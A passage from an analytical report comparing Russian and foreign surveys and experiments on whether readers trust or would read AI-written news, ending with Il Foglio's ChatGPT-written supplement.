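The 68% combines the 35% of respondents who relied on AI answers if they came with links to authoritative sources, the 22% who relied on them because AI analyses a large amount of data, and the 11% who thought neural networks were unbiased and could not lie. Faves left out another 19%, who trusted the answers only in part because they thought AI makes too many mistakes. Including this group would raise the total to 87%, while excluding the respondents who wanted links would lower it to 33%.

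More than half of the reported trust therefore depends on who vouches for the answer. The share who wanted links to authoritative sources rose from 18% to 35%, accounting for 17 of the 25 points by which trust grew. At least some of those sources are presumably news outlets with human journalists. A fully AI-written outlet could link to them too, but its readers would then be trusting the cited outlets and might reasonably go straight to them.

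The finding is convenient for Faves, a communications agency. Its founder, Yulia Tsareva, advised businesses to try to appear in reputable media, which such agencies normally help clients do. This does not make the numbers wrong, but it may explain why Faves offered authoritative links as a reason for trust.

A week earlier, CNews's *Россияне отказываются от сайтов в пользу нейросетей* (2026) had reported another Faves result, that 89% of internet users rely on AI answers when they search with Yandex or Google, up from 52%. The 89% includes 43% who usually found the AI answer sufficient and 45% who read it and then looked for more information elsewhere. (The two figures add up to 88%, presumably because of rounding.) "Rely" is a strong word for the second group, which makes up about half of the 89%.

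Much of the increase also came from search engines showing AI answers to more people. The share of respondents who had never come across these answers fell from nearly 25% in 2025 to 3% in 2026. Among those who had seen them, the share who used them rose from about 69% to 92%. If that share had stayed at 69%, wider exposure would have lifted overall use from 52% to about 67%. The rest of the rise suggests that people became more willing to use the answers, unless the 2026 survey reached keener users.

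### Different people or different questions

The organisations that ran these surveys presumably paid for them as well, and most of them sell something related to the subject.

| Survey | Who ran it | What they sell | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in daily life, October 2025 | Sber and Rambler&Co | Banking, the GigaChat model, news sites | 75% treat AI recommendations as advice |
| AI tasks, May 2026 | VCIOM | Research and consulting | 59% reject AI in government, 61% accept it for weather forecasts |
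| AI in media, August 2026 | Rambler&Co and SHUM | News sites and an AI portal; SHUM awards a prize | 55% prefer human-written texts |
| Trust in AI search, October 2026 | Faves | Communications services | 68% trust AI answers |
| AI in art, November 2026 | KION Music and Hi-Tech Mail | Music streaming, technology news | 59% oppose AI in creative work |
| Information technology, yearly | ROMIR and the Higher School of Economics | Market research, university education | AI users rose from 27.3% to 39.2% |

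Commercial interest does not fully explain the results, since Rambler&Co and Sber both promote AI products yet published doubts about AI. Neither Faves nor Rambler&Co is known to have used a random sample, so differences between their samples could account for part of the contrast between their results. But attitudes also depend heavily on the task. VCIOM's respondents accepted AI in weather forecasting and rejected it in government, which sample differences cannot explain because the same people answered both questions. The art survey shows a similar spread within one sample.

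Searching also differs from choosing a newspaper. People who search have their own question, get an AI answer without asking for it, and can check the links below. They have to scroll past the answer to avoid it. Readers of a fully AI-written outlet let AI decide what to report as well as how to word it, and may not know what it left out. People can also easily refuse such an outlet as long as there are others to read.

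Many people probably use AI answers in search but would refuse to read an outlet written entirely by AI. If Faves's 89% and the October poll's 37% applied to the same population, at least 26% of it would do both, because the two shares add up to 126%. That would be about 70% of those who refuse. The two samples differ, so the real overlap could be smaller. To measure it, a survey would have to ask the same people both questions.

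## What surveys in other countries found

In July 2024, Swiss researchers asked the same 1,287 people whether they would read articles written entirely by AI, articles that journalists wrote with AI's help, and articles that journalists wrote alone. Of the foreign surveys, this one came closest to Rambler&Co's main question. Surveys in Britain, the United States and elsewhere asked related questions, such as how comfortable people are with AI-made news.

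### Would people read it?

fög, a media research centre at the University of Zurich, conducted the Swiss survey. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Journalismus* (Vogler, Fürst et al., 2024) reports that 23.8% of respondents would read articles written entirely by AI and 55.2% would not. For articles written without AI, the figures were 83.3% and 5.6%.

The second pair of figures gives a baseline that the Russian poll lacks. Some of the 37% who refused in Russia may read little news or distrust any outlet they don't know. Such people can explain little of the Swiss result, because only 5.6% refused human-written articles.

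*Fragebogen zur Studie*, a separate document by Vogler, Fürst and colleagues (2024), gives the exact wording of the Swiss question. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement that they would read media articles written entirely by AI. The researchers counted 5 to 7 as yes and 1 to 3 as no, so the 55.2% includes people who chose 3, a mild no. In Rambler&Co's poll, people with mild objections could choose a softer answer than "would not read it", which may be one reason the Russian figure is lower. The Swiss question was also about articles rather than outlets, and a reader can skip an article without giving up the newspaper.

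In Russia, 37% reacted badly, and the figure would rise to 58% if everyone in the unexplained fifth of respondents did too. The Swiss figure of 55.2% falls within that range, so the two surveys don't show which country is more opposed.

The respondents came from a commercial online panel, with quotas for language region, sex, age and education. They represent internet users aged 16 to 79 in German- and French-speaking Switzerland. The researchers give a margin of error of 3 points, although the sample is not random.

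In the same survey, 61.1% said they were willing to pay for journalism written without AI, and 6.2% said so for articles written entirely by AI. A different survey found that 17% of people in Switzerland had actually paid for online news. The gap between 61.1% and 17% suggests how far stated intentions can be from behaviour, but Vogler and colleagues point out that their question also covered print and other offline media, so overstated intentions do not explain all of it.

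Willingness to read such articles had fallen by 5.3 points since the year before. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der journalistischen Nachrichtenproduktion* (Vogler, Eisenegger and colleagues, 2023) reported 29.1%, using a different sample of 1,254 people from the same panel. The fall is probably real, since random samples of these sizes would rarely differ by more than 3.4 points by chance. The upper age limit also rose from 74 to 79, and older people were less willing. But if people over 74 made up a twentieth of the 2024 sample and all of them refused, the higher limit would explain only about 1.5 points of the fall.

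In Switzerland in 2023, 41.2% of people aged 25 to 34 would read fully AI-written articles, compared with 21.7% of those aged 55 and over. So would 37.2% of highly educated people and 22.7% of the least educated. In Russia, Levada found that online publications reach more people aged 25 to 39 and more people with higher education. If Russian attitudes follow the Swiss pattern, Rambler&Co's visitors are more open to AI-written news than the country as a whole, and 37% is too low as a national figure.

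The 2024 figures appear to be fög's latest on this question. A later study at the University of Zurich surveyed media professionals instead of readers, and the university's *Half of Swiss Population Wary When AI Reports on Science* (2025) covers only science reporting.

### Why 72% in Britain is not double 37% in Russia

YouGov polled 2,014 British adults online on 19 and 20 February 2026 and weighted the answers by age, gender, education, region and social grade. Of those polled, 72% said they would be less likely to read an article partly written by a large language model, and 3% said they would be more likely. The other 25% presumably saw no difference or didn't know, though YouGov does not print the question.

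The British question is about AI use in part of one article rather than in every text in an outlet, which should make the British figure lower. But "less likely" is a milder reaction than "would not read it", which should make the figure higher. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

The two results could come from identical populations. Suppose that, of every 100 readers, 37 would stop reading because of AI, 35 would read less, 25 would not care and 3 would read more. If they reacted the same way to partial and full use of AI, 37% would refuse in Rambler&Co's poll and 72% would say they were less likely to read in YouGov's. In reality, a fully AI-written outlet would probably put off more than 72% of Britons, but the share who would refuse to read it could be well above or below 37%.

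The favourable answers are not directly comparable either, because the 11% in Russia said their trust would grow, while the 3% in Britain said they would be more likely to read.

About a quarter of the British respondents (26%) believed they had already read a news article partly written by AI. YouGov describes this group as slightly more favourable, but 73% of them were still less likely to read such articles, almost the same share as among all respondents. Another 9% were more likely to, a larger share than among all respondents, so experience may have won over some people who had been indifferent. It is also uncertain who had actually read such an article, because 59% of all respondents were not confident that they could spot one.

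### Comfort and confidence

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) compares answers to the same questions in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The institute is a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each country between 5 June and 15 July 2025. It set quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning, and weighted the results by the same traits.

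On average, 12% of respondents were "very" or "somewhat" comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 62% with news made entirely by a human journalist. The gap was especially large in Denmark and the UK, and smaller in Japan and Argentina. These results do not include Russia.

Comfort is a demanding measure, since 38% did not say they were comfortable even with news made entirely by people. Of the 88% who did not say they were comfortable with AI-made news, some were presumably neutral and others may dislike it but read it anyway, so the figure does not measure how many would refuse it.

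The institute gives no conventional margin of error and treats differences of two points or less as too small to interpret. YouGov gives a margin of 2% for its own British poll, which presumably used the same kind of panel.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* added Australia, Finland and Norway to the countries surveyed. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12% of people were again comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Over the same year, the share of people who had used generative AI to get information in the past week rose from 24% to 38%.

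This suggests that using AI does not by itself make people want AI-made news, much as ROMIR's results suggested for Russia. The new countries complicate the comparison, however. If comfort had risen to 14% in the original six countries and was 8% in the three new ones, the average would still be 12%. Many respondents were also judging something they had rarely knowingly seen. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents across the nine countries recalled seeing an AI label in the previous week.

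People who choose to get news from AI are more likely to trust it. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), based on 48 markets, puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. The Decoder reports that 44% of active users in the same study trust AI-generated news. If "active users" means that 10%, those who trust it are about 4% of all respondents. As with trust in AI search answers, this trust may not extend to an outlet where AI picks the stories.

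The American evidence comes from a better sample. The *2025 Survey on Americans’ Attitudes about Journalism and AI* (2025), by the University of Minnesota and Poynter, a non-profit institute that trains journalists, covers 1,128 adults who answered between 6 and 10 March 2025. They belonged to a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits from randomly selected households, and the data were weighted by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, and region.

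The survey's margin of error is 3.94 points. The simple formula gives 2.92 points, but weighting increased the variance by a factor of 1.82, which multiplies the margin by the square root of 1.82, about 1.35. The overall response rate, counting refusals at each stage, was 3%.

When asked about news organisations using AI to write the text of articles, 20% of Americans had a great deal of confidence or some, 29% had a little, 30% had none at all and 19% didn't know. People who lack confidence in a newsroom may still be willing to read its work.

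*As newsrooms look to innovate with AI, Americans remain skeptical and distrusting* (Toff, 2025) reports a survey that included eight true-or-false questions about how the news business works. Respondents who scored well used AI more than others did but had less confidence in AI-written news stories.

The most widely quoted figure from this survey is that 49% had no interest in a chatbot that answers questions from a news organisation's published reporting. Poynter (2025) reported this as nearly half of Americans not wanting news from generative AI, and Futurism wrote that they don't want AI "reporting the news to them". Those versions sound close to Rambler&Co's question, but the respondents were turning down a tool for searching articles, most of which journalists had presumably written.

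### The results side by side

| Survey | Respondents | AI alone | With people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambler&Co, Russia, October 2026 | More than 2,000 site visitors | 37% would not read the outlet | 56% support developing AI in the media under human control |
| Vogler and colleagues, Switzerland, July 2024 | 1,287, online panel with quotas | 23.8% would read such articles, 55.2% would not | 53.6% would read articles by journalists using AI; 83.3% articles without AI |
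| Poynter/University of Minnesota, United States, March 2025 | 1,128, probability sample | 10% might use a news chatbot even if it sometimes made mistakes | 39% would use one only if editors verified its answers |
| Reuters Institute, six countries, June–July 2025 | About 2,000 per country, online panel with quotas | 12% comfortable | 21% comfortable with human oversight, 43% if a person leads, 62% without AI |
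| YouGov, Britain, February 2026 | 2,014, online, weighted | 91% want disclosure if no human editor is involved | 80% want disclosure for news with an editor; 72% less likely to read a partly AI-written article |
| Reuters Institute, nine countries, 2026 | Online survey | 12% comfortable | – |

### How much a human check helps

People are more comfortable with news when humans help make it, but human checking seems to matter less than human writing. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made by AI with some human oversight, 43% with news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, and 62% with news made entirely by a human. Oversight therefore accounted for only 9 points of the 50-point difference. The effect of checking alone may be even smaller, if respondents took "some human oversight" to mean that people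 had also done some of the work.

One possible reason is that people doubt the checks take place. Only 33% thought journalists "always" or "often" check AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it. A promise of human oversight may therefore be least reassuring to that second group.

The Swiss results show a larger effect, but for a different arrangement, in which journalists wrote the articles with AI's support. Only 24.2% of respondents would refuse to read such articles, while 55.2% would refuse articles written entirely by AI. More than half of those who refused fully AI-written articles, or at least 31% of all respondents, therefore did not refuse the journalists' articles. Vogler and colleagues did not ask whether people would read an AI's article after an editor had checked it.

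Checking by editors mattered most in the American question about chatbots. Only 10% of respondents said they might use such a tool even if it sometimes made mistakes, and another 39% said they would use it only if editors verified the answers, so checking could raise the share of potential users from 10% to 49%. However, the first option mentioned mistakes and the second promised accuracy, which made the benefit of having editors very obvious. The 39% also didn't commit to using the tool if editors verified its answers.

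Many readers want to be told about AI even when an editor is involved. In Britain, 91% wanted AI-written news to be disclosed, and 80% still did when an editor was involved. In the United States, 72% thought it very or somewhat important to disclose AI-written text even when reporters and editors verify the facts. In Switzerland, 93.4% thought it important that journalists carefully check information from AI, but this seems to be a minimum requirement, and meeting it would not necessarily make respondents want the article.

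This makes the 56% in the Russian poll less promising for an outlet that keeps its editors but replaces its writers with AI, since many of those respondents may still want people to write the news.

### Weather reports, votes and spelling

Acceptance of articles written entirely by AI depends heavily on the topic. When Vogler and colleagues surveyed people in 2023, 61.2% found such articles acceptable for routine news such as weather and share prices, 48.6% for celebrities, 41.1% for sport, 25.9% for science, 16.4% for Swiss politics and 15.9% for international politics.

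More than twice as many people accepted fully AI-written weather and market reports as said they would read fully AI-written articles in general (29.1%). At least 32% of respondents must therefore have accepted the reports without saying they would read AI-written articles in general. They may find such reports acceptable without wanting to read them, but more likely the general question made them think of politics. In *Swiss People Highly Skeptical towards AI in Journalism*, Scheidegger quotes Daniel Vogler, who led the study, as saying that many people probably picture "text robots" when they hear about AI in journalism. In Russia, too, fewer than 37% might have rejected an outlet limited to forecasts and match results.

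However, only 21.8% accepted fully AI-written reports on votes and elections, even though software can turn vote counts into standard sentences as easily as football scores, and Swiss media already used it to write up local results. Respondents seem to have cared about how serious the subject was as well as how simple the writing was.

Surveys found more support for using AI in tasks that leave the writing to people. In 2024, 78% of Swiss respondents thought it sensible for the media to use AI for translation, 64.5% for analysing data and 58.7% for research, but only 41.1% for headlines and 25.6% for writing articles. The order was similar in the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, where 55% were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar, 53% with translation, 41% with headlines, 30% with rewriting an article for different readers and 19% with an artificial presenter or author.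 Among Americans, 33% had at least some confidence in AI for charts and infographics, compared with 20% for the text of articles.

Correcting spelling was the most accepted of these tasks in the Reuters Institute's results, and proofreading was the only use for which fewer than half of YouGov's respondents (49%) wanted disclosure. The 63% of Rambler&Co's respondents who chose correct spelling as AI's main benefit therefore picked a use that people elsewhere also readily accept. Headlines ranked second among the formats in Russia, but between the technical tasks and the writing in Switzerland and the six countries.

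People also object to some uses in which AI writes nothing. ARD MEDIA, which sells advertising for the German public broadcaster ARD, surveyed 1,063 German speakers aged 16 to 69 online in April 2026. ARD MEDIA's *Wahrnehmung von KI in Programm und Werbung* (2026) reports that 64% accepted AI helping with journalistic research, while 64% rejected letting it decide which news they see. In Switzerland, 41.9% thought it sensible for AI to show people articles that match their interests. If AI chooses an outlet's stories as well as writing them, people could therefore have a second objection, which editors could remove by choosing the stories themselves.

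## What experiments with labels and texts found

The surveys in Russia and abroad asked people about AI-written news without giving them any to read. Someone who rejects it may expect dull or inaccurate articles, or may object to a machine author however good the articles are. Experiments can separate these objections because researchers can change the text and its label independently.

### Separating the text from its author

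The researchers start with articles by journalists and articles by an AI program on the same subjects. They show each article to some readers under a human label and to others under an AI label, so half of the labels are false. Each reader gets one of the four combinations of text and label at random. The four groups therefore start out alike on average, and any difference in their ratings too large for chance must come from the text or the label.

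Random assignment also removes much of the bias that comes from using volunteers. People who dislike AI may be overrepresented in the experiment, but they are about equally common in all four groups. The result may still not hold for people who would never take part.

Suppose 400 readers, 100 in each group, rate their trust in an article from 1 to 7. These average ratings are invented:

| | Human label | AI label |
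|---|---|---|
| Human text | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| AI text | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The AI label lowers the rating of the human text by 0.8 points and that of the AI text by 0.6, an average of 0.7. The AI text scores 0.2 points higher than the human text under the human label and 0.4 higher under the AI label, an average of 0.3.

A study that labelled every article truthfully would compare only the 5.2 with the 4.8 and find the AI article 0.4 points behind. That gap is the sum of the label's effect (−0.7) and the text's effect (+0.3). A researcher might conclude that AI writes worse, although these readers slightly preferred its text.

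If the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 1.2, both effects are larger than their margin of error of about 0.24 points. The label's effect was 0.8 points on the human text and 0.6 on the AI text, but the margin of error for that 0.2-point difference is 0.47. With 400 readers, the experiment couldn't establish whether the label lowers ratings of human writing more than ratings of AI writing.

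Few experiments use the full design. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, reviewed 47 studies of AI in journalism and called for more experiments that vary authorship and disclosure separately. Rossner, Cassel and Huschens (2024) came close to the full design. They put correct, swapped or no labels above articles and found no effect on credibility or trust. Most other experiments leave out at least one of the four groups, so it matters which groups each one compared.

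### Two Russian studies

In *Authorship Attribution and Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Texts*, Matveev and Matveeva (2026) varied only the label. They recruited 183 Russian-speaking volunteers, mostly students with an average age of about 22, and had them all read the same passage of about 280 words on superconductors. One group saw no notice below the passage, another saw a notice that AI had generated it, and another saw a notice that AI had generated it and a person had edited it. The participants then took a five-question quiz on the passage and rated their trust in it and their willingness to use or share it.

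| Notice | Trust (1–7) | Willingness to use or share (1–7) | Quiz score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| AI-generated | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| AI-generated, human-edited | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

The plain AI notice hardly changed what the students understood but greatly lowered their trust. Matveev and Matveeva report the effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, corrected for small samples. The effect was 1.48 for trust and 1.10 for intended use, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

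The paper overstates this result in one place by saying that the average trust rating halved. The scale starts at 1, so trust fell from 4.6 points above the bottom to 3.1, a loss of about a third. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the groups' quiz scores were statistically equivalent. These errors don't change the averages, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on one small study.

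The words "human-edited" restored trust almost to its level without a notice. Each group had only about 61 people, so the remaining loss could be anywhere from zero to half a point. Because the experiment included no human-written passage and no human label, it can't show whether the students would have trusted a scientist's text more.

IDLab, a research laboratory at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), presented the other study, *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI*, in 2025. The researchers took 25 popular questions, such as "What started WWII?", from Quora and Stack Overflow, two websites where users answer each other's questions. They paired a human answer to each question with answers from four of the best language models at the time. They recruited 846 participants through the paid survey platform Prolific, and each participant chose between a human and an AI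 answer to each of five questions. For 401 participants, selected at random, the answers were labeled as human or AI.

Participants who didn't know the source chose the human answer 29% of the time, and those who knew chose it 33% of the time. HSE's *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?* calls this "a strong bias against machine-generated content". That is hard to reconcile with a shift of less than four points, and participants who knew the source still chose the AI answer two thirds of the time. The margin of error on the shift is about three points if every choice was independent, and probably somewhat more because each person made several choices. The true effect of knowing the source could therefore be close to zero.

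The preference for AI answers was much larger than the effect of disclosure, but length may explain part of that preference. Human answers averaged 1,515 characters, while the four models' averages ranged from 1,854 to 2,265, so some participants may have chosen the answer that looked more thorough.

The two studies suggest that an AI label lowers people's opinion of a text, and experiments on headlines found the same. But neither study is a close substitute for an experiment on news. Readers of breaking news usually depend on whoever gathered the facts, whereas the facts about superconductors are in textbooks, and a programmer can test an answer from Stack Overflow by running the code. The passage and the answers also were not published by a newspaper. The two studies differ so much from each other that they give little idea of how large the effect would be for news.

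### Labels on headlines and articles

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments that much of the later work builds on. In the summer of 2023, nearly 2,000 Americans each saw 16 news headlines, half of them true and half false. People, including journalists, had written some versions, and ChatGPT had written the others. Half of the participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them.

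An AI label lowered the ratings of AI-written headlines by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, or nearly 3 points out of 100. Human-written headlines falsely labeled as AI-written lost about as much. A label that marked false headlines as false lowered ratings by 0.56 points, more than three times the effect of the AI label. Without any labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones. The AI-written text therefore raised ratings while the AI label lowered them, as in the invented example.

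In the second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi looked for the reason. They told some participants that "AI-generated" meant that AI had polished a journalist's text, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. With these definitions, the label had no detectable effect. When they said it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, ratings fell about as much as when they gave no definition. Readers apparently assume full automation unless told otherwise.

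A clear explanation might therefore remove the penalty for a newspaper that uses AI to tidy up its reporters' copy. It would not help a fully AI-written outlet, where readers' assumption about the writing is correct. An outlet whose editors check everything might do better, since the "human-edited" notice in *Authorship Attribution and Trust* restored most of the students' trust. In the Reuters Institute's survey, however, human oversight made people only slightly more comfortable with AI-made news. The survey's respondents judged news made with different amounts of human work, while each student judged a single passage and may simply have liked it.

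Altay and Gilardi compare their results with two other American experiments. Longoni and colleagues found that an AI label on human-written headlines lowered their perceived accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points out of 100. Toff and Simon found that labeling whole articles written by AI made readers rate them 3.6 points less trustworthy, though not less accurate or fair. Much of the loss of trust disappeared when the article came with a list of the sources the AI had used.

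Several teams have found that an AI label makes news look slightly worse. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with an article about a universal basic income in Britain. A disclaimer at the bottom named ChatGPT as the author. The disclaimer reduced readers' confidence in the article's accuracy but had limited effects on their interest in the policy, their support for it and their concern about online misinformation.

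Labels don't always have this effect. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but it didn't change how accurate they found the message, how willing they were to share it, or how far it moved their opinions. It may have mattered that the label credited an "expert AI model", which sounds more reassuring than "AI-generated", and that the messages weren't news.

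Licenji and Hoxha found similar disagreement across their 47 studies. Of the 28 with a clear result on credibility, five found lower credibility when readers believed AI was the author, six found higher credibility, eight found no difference and nine had mixed results. Of the 15 with a clear result on trust, four found less trust, none found more, six found no difference and five had mixed results.

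A count like this gives a small study as much weight as a large one, and small studies can easily miss a small effect. A loss of 3 points out of 100 is about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, which is less than the 0.24 margin of error in the invented experiment with 400 readers. The median study in the review had even fewer participants, about 336. Many of the "no difference" results are therefore compatible with the small penalty that Altay and Gilardi measured, and hardly any study of that size could rule it out.

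Explaining AI use in more detail can also reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no notice of AI use, a one-line notice and a detailed one. The detailed notice lowered trust and led fewer participants to subscribe, while the one-line notice did about as well as no notice. Participants also checked the article's sources most often after the detailed notice, which an editor might welcome. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which appears to summarize the same experiment, adds that participants still preferred detailed notices. An outlet that gives readers the detail they ask for in surveys may therefore lose some of their trust.

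### Trust in a whole outlet

Rambler&Co asked about an outlet, and readers may judge an outlet differently from a single article. Rae (2024), in *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, showed people human-written texts, including news, labeled as written by a person, a person with AI help, or AI. The label made no difference to how participants judged the content, but they felt more negative about the creator when they thought AI was involved. If readers judge outlets the way these participants judged creators, an outlet could lose their goodwill even when they find nothing wrong with its articles.

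In *AI in the Newsroom*, Nanz, Binder and Matthes (2025) tested reactions to a news outlet directly by describing a fictional online one to 1,261 people in Germany. Some were told that generative AI produced its news, and the others that trained journalists did. Participants trusted the AI outlet less, particularly when it covered politics rather than entertainment, and were less willing to accept advertising on it.

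The German participants' willingness to pay did not change, though. In the Swiss survey, far more people were willing to pay for journalism without AI than for articles written entirely by AI. The results may differ because the Swiss respondents were asked about both and could express a preference, while each German participant considered only one way of producing the news. It is also possible that few people wanted to pay for an outlet they had never heard of, whoever wrote it, so their willingness to pay could not have fallen much.

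The closest experiment to the poll's question is American. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, told 2,011 people that some items came from "AI News", a source that published only AI-generated items "without any human intervention". The source was fictitious, but participants didn't know that. Each of them saw five pairs of social media posts and decided which post in each pair was more trustworthy and which they would rather read in more detail. The researchers varied the source, the author, the topic and other features at random, which allowed them to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. (Such a design is known as a conjoint experiment.)

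Participants rated AI-attributed news about as badly as news from an outlet on the other side of politics (left-leaning MSNBC for Republicans, Fox News for Democrats), both for trust and for willingness to read. This held for divisive and less divisive topics, and largely regardless of participants' earlier attitudes to AI or trust in the media. Many people avoid the other side's outlets, so this is considerable resistance. But the result doesn't give a refusal rate to compare with 37%, because participants had to choose one post from each pair.

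Many people refuse AI-written news, even though a label lowers a headline's score by only 3 points out of 100. This may be partly because averages hide large differences between readers. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which disclosure lowered average quality ratings because some readers became very critical, while others didn't react at all.

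This can't be the whole explanation. Even if 37% of the participants accounted for the entire loss of 0.17 points in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, each of them would have lowered their ratings by only about half a point on a six-point scale. That is noticeable, but too small a drop to be much of a reason to give up a newspaper. If readers in Russia react similarly, many of those who refuse an AI outlet probably have reasons other than the accuracy of its headlines. They may want a person to answer for the news, or dislike the idea of journalists losing their jobs.

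### Reading on after the disclosure

In May 2024, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues at the University of Zurich had 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland read news excerpts before asking whether they wanted more AI-written news (*Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, 2024). Each person read two excerpts of up to 150 words about Swiss politics. One group got articles from the public broadcaster SRF, another got ChatGPT's rewrites of those articles, and a third got articles that ChatGPT had written from the original title and opening lines. The participants did not yet know who had written the excerpts.

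The three groups gave almost the same ratings for credibility, readability and expertise. An equivalence test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The credibility result is a little disturbing, because ChatGPT had only a title and a few lines to work from and had to supply the rest itself. The ratings measure how credible an article looks, and an article with invented details can look credible.

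The researchers then told participants how the excerpts were produced and asked whether they would continue reading the full articles. On a five-point scale, readers of the AI-written excerpts were 0.70 points more willing than readers of the SRF excerpts, and readers of the rewrites were 0.57 points more willing. These effects are fairly large, though Gilardi and colleagues suspect that curiosity explains them. Some participants may have wanted to go back and look for signs of AI.

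Willingness to read AI-generated news in future was about the same in all three groups. Readers of the AI-written excerpts scored 0.16 points higher than readers of the SRF ones, a difference that chance could easily explain, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest improvement. This second question is much closer to the one Rambler&Co asked. The result suggests that people can read a decent AI-written article, find it as credible as a journalist's, want to see the rest of it, and still feel the same about AI-written news in general.

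The rise in curiosity is less well supported than the label penalty because it comes from one experiment in one country. When participants learned the source probably mattered too. The Swiss participants learned the author's identity after reading something they found acceptable, while Zoizner's participants knew the source before they chose. A reader who sees an AI label at the top of an article, or answers a poll about an AI outlet, is closer to the situation of Zoizner's participants.

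### Can readers recognise AI text?

Someone might recognise AI text and still find it credible, so equal ratings don't prove that people can't recognise it. Researchers have also tested recognition directly. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 people to tell bots from humans in social media discussions, and the participants did poorly. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues used rephrased texts, summaries of news articles and persuasive writing. Their participants couldn't distinguish AI texts from human ones without labels, but when the texts were labelled, they favoured those marked "Human Generated" by more than 30%.

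People may even do worse than guessing. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) describes a study by Porter and Machery in which participants were more likely to judge poems by ChatGPT 3.5 to be human work than poems by real poets. Participants found the AI poems more accessible, liked them more, and took this as a sign that a person had written them. News readers could make the same mistake if they assume that a journalist must have written any clear, well-organised article. Models have improved a great deal since ChatGPT 3.5, though readers have also had more practice.

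Many Russians nevertheless think they are good at recognising AI-made content, including 70% of respondents in the June Faves survey. CNews reports that, among the 1,217 adults surveyed, confidence was highest in people aged 31 to 40 (85%) and lowest in those under 30 (56%). Nobody tested whether they were right. The question covered content in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of pictures, where a strange-looking hand can show that AI was used. When YouGov asked Britons specifically about news articles, most were not confident.

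This matters for the 37%, who can avoid unlabelled AI articles only by recognising them. If they try, they may skip more articles by journalists than by AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader comes across 20 unlabelled articles by AI and 80 by journalists, and correctly classifies 70% of each. If the reader skips everything that seems to be by AI, they will skip 14 of the AI articles and read the other six, but they will also skip 24 articles by journalists. A reader who can only guess will skip ten articles by AI and 40 by journalists.

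Avoiding a whole outlet is easier than avoiding individual articles, because a reader has to learn only once that AI writes it, perhaps from a notice on the site or a report elsewhere. But the outlet has a reason not to tell readers. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations lost trust by disclosing their use of AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. An AI-written outlet that hid its methods would probably lose fewer readers at first than one that disclosed them, and its later losses would depend on how many readers found out.

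## What happened when outlets published AI-written text

In March 2025 the Italian newspaper Il Foglio began selling a four-page daily supplement in which ChatGPT wrote every article. The supplement came closer than most publications to the entirely AI-written outlet described in the Rambler&Co poll, and its editor has explained in detail how it worked. Small publishers in several countries have since started news sites that run almost entirely on AI. Other sites have published large amounts of AI-written text under invented writers' names.

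### The AI edition of Il Foglio

Il Foglio is a small national daily, founded in 1996 and better known for commentary than for scoops, according to The Fix's *Il Foglio AI and the automation of opinion journalism*. This suited the experiment, because a program can write an opinion piece about Vladimir Putin without interviewing anyone. AFP counted about 22 articles and three editorials in the AI edition, which came with the regular newspaper.

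Accounts of how the paper commissioned these texts differ. AFP reported in the first week that Il Foglio's 20 or so journalists asked ChatGPT for a story on a particular subject in a particular tone. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Experiment* (2025) reports that the editor-in-chief, Claudio Cerasa, wrote the instructions himself each morning. Cerasa's account, Il Foglio's *A one-month experiment* (2025), supports this version and adds that two assistants worked with him. His instructions set each article's topic, length, style and tone, and what it should prove.

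Columbia Journalism Review and Cerasa also give different accounts of how the articles were checked. Cerasa told the magazine that he dropped articles with too many errors and left a few errors in the others, to show readers what mistakes AI makes. The magazine adds that he never refined the results. In his own account, he often sent articles back. ChatGPT kept writing about Donald Trump as if he were still campaigning, so the editors asked for a new version almost every day. They also asked for changes when an article went against the newspaper's views, for example by calling the South American trade bloc Mercosur dangerous. Both accounts can be true if Cerasa never edited the words himself but had ChatGPT rewrite them.

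Il Foglio AI was therefore written entirely by AI with a good deal of human direction, but the text was checked less thoroughly than most readers would expect under human oversight. Any poll respondents who imagined a newspaper that runs itself were picturing a different kind of outlet.

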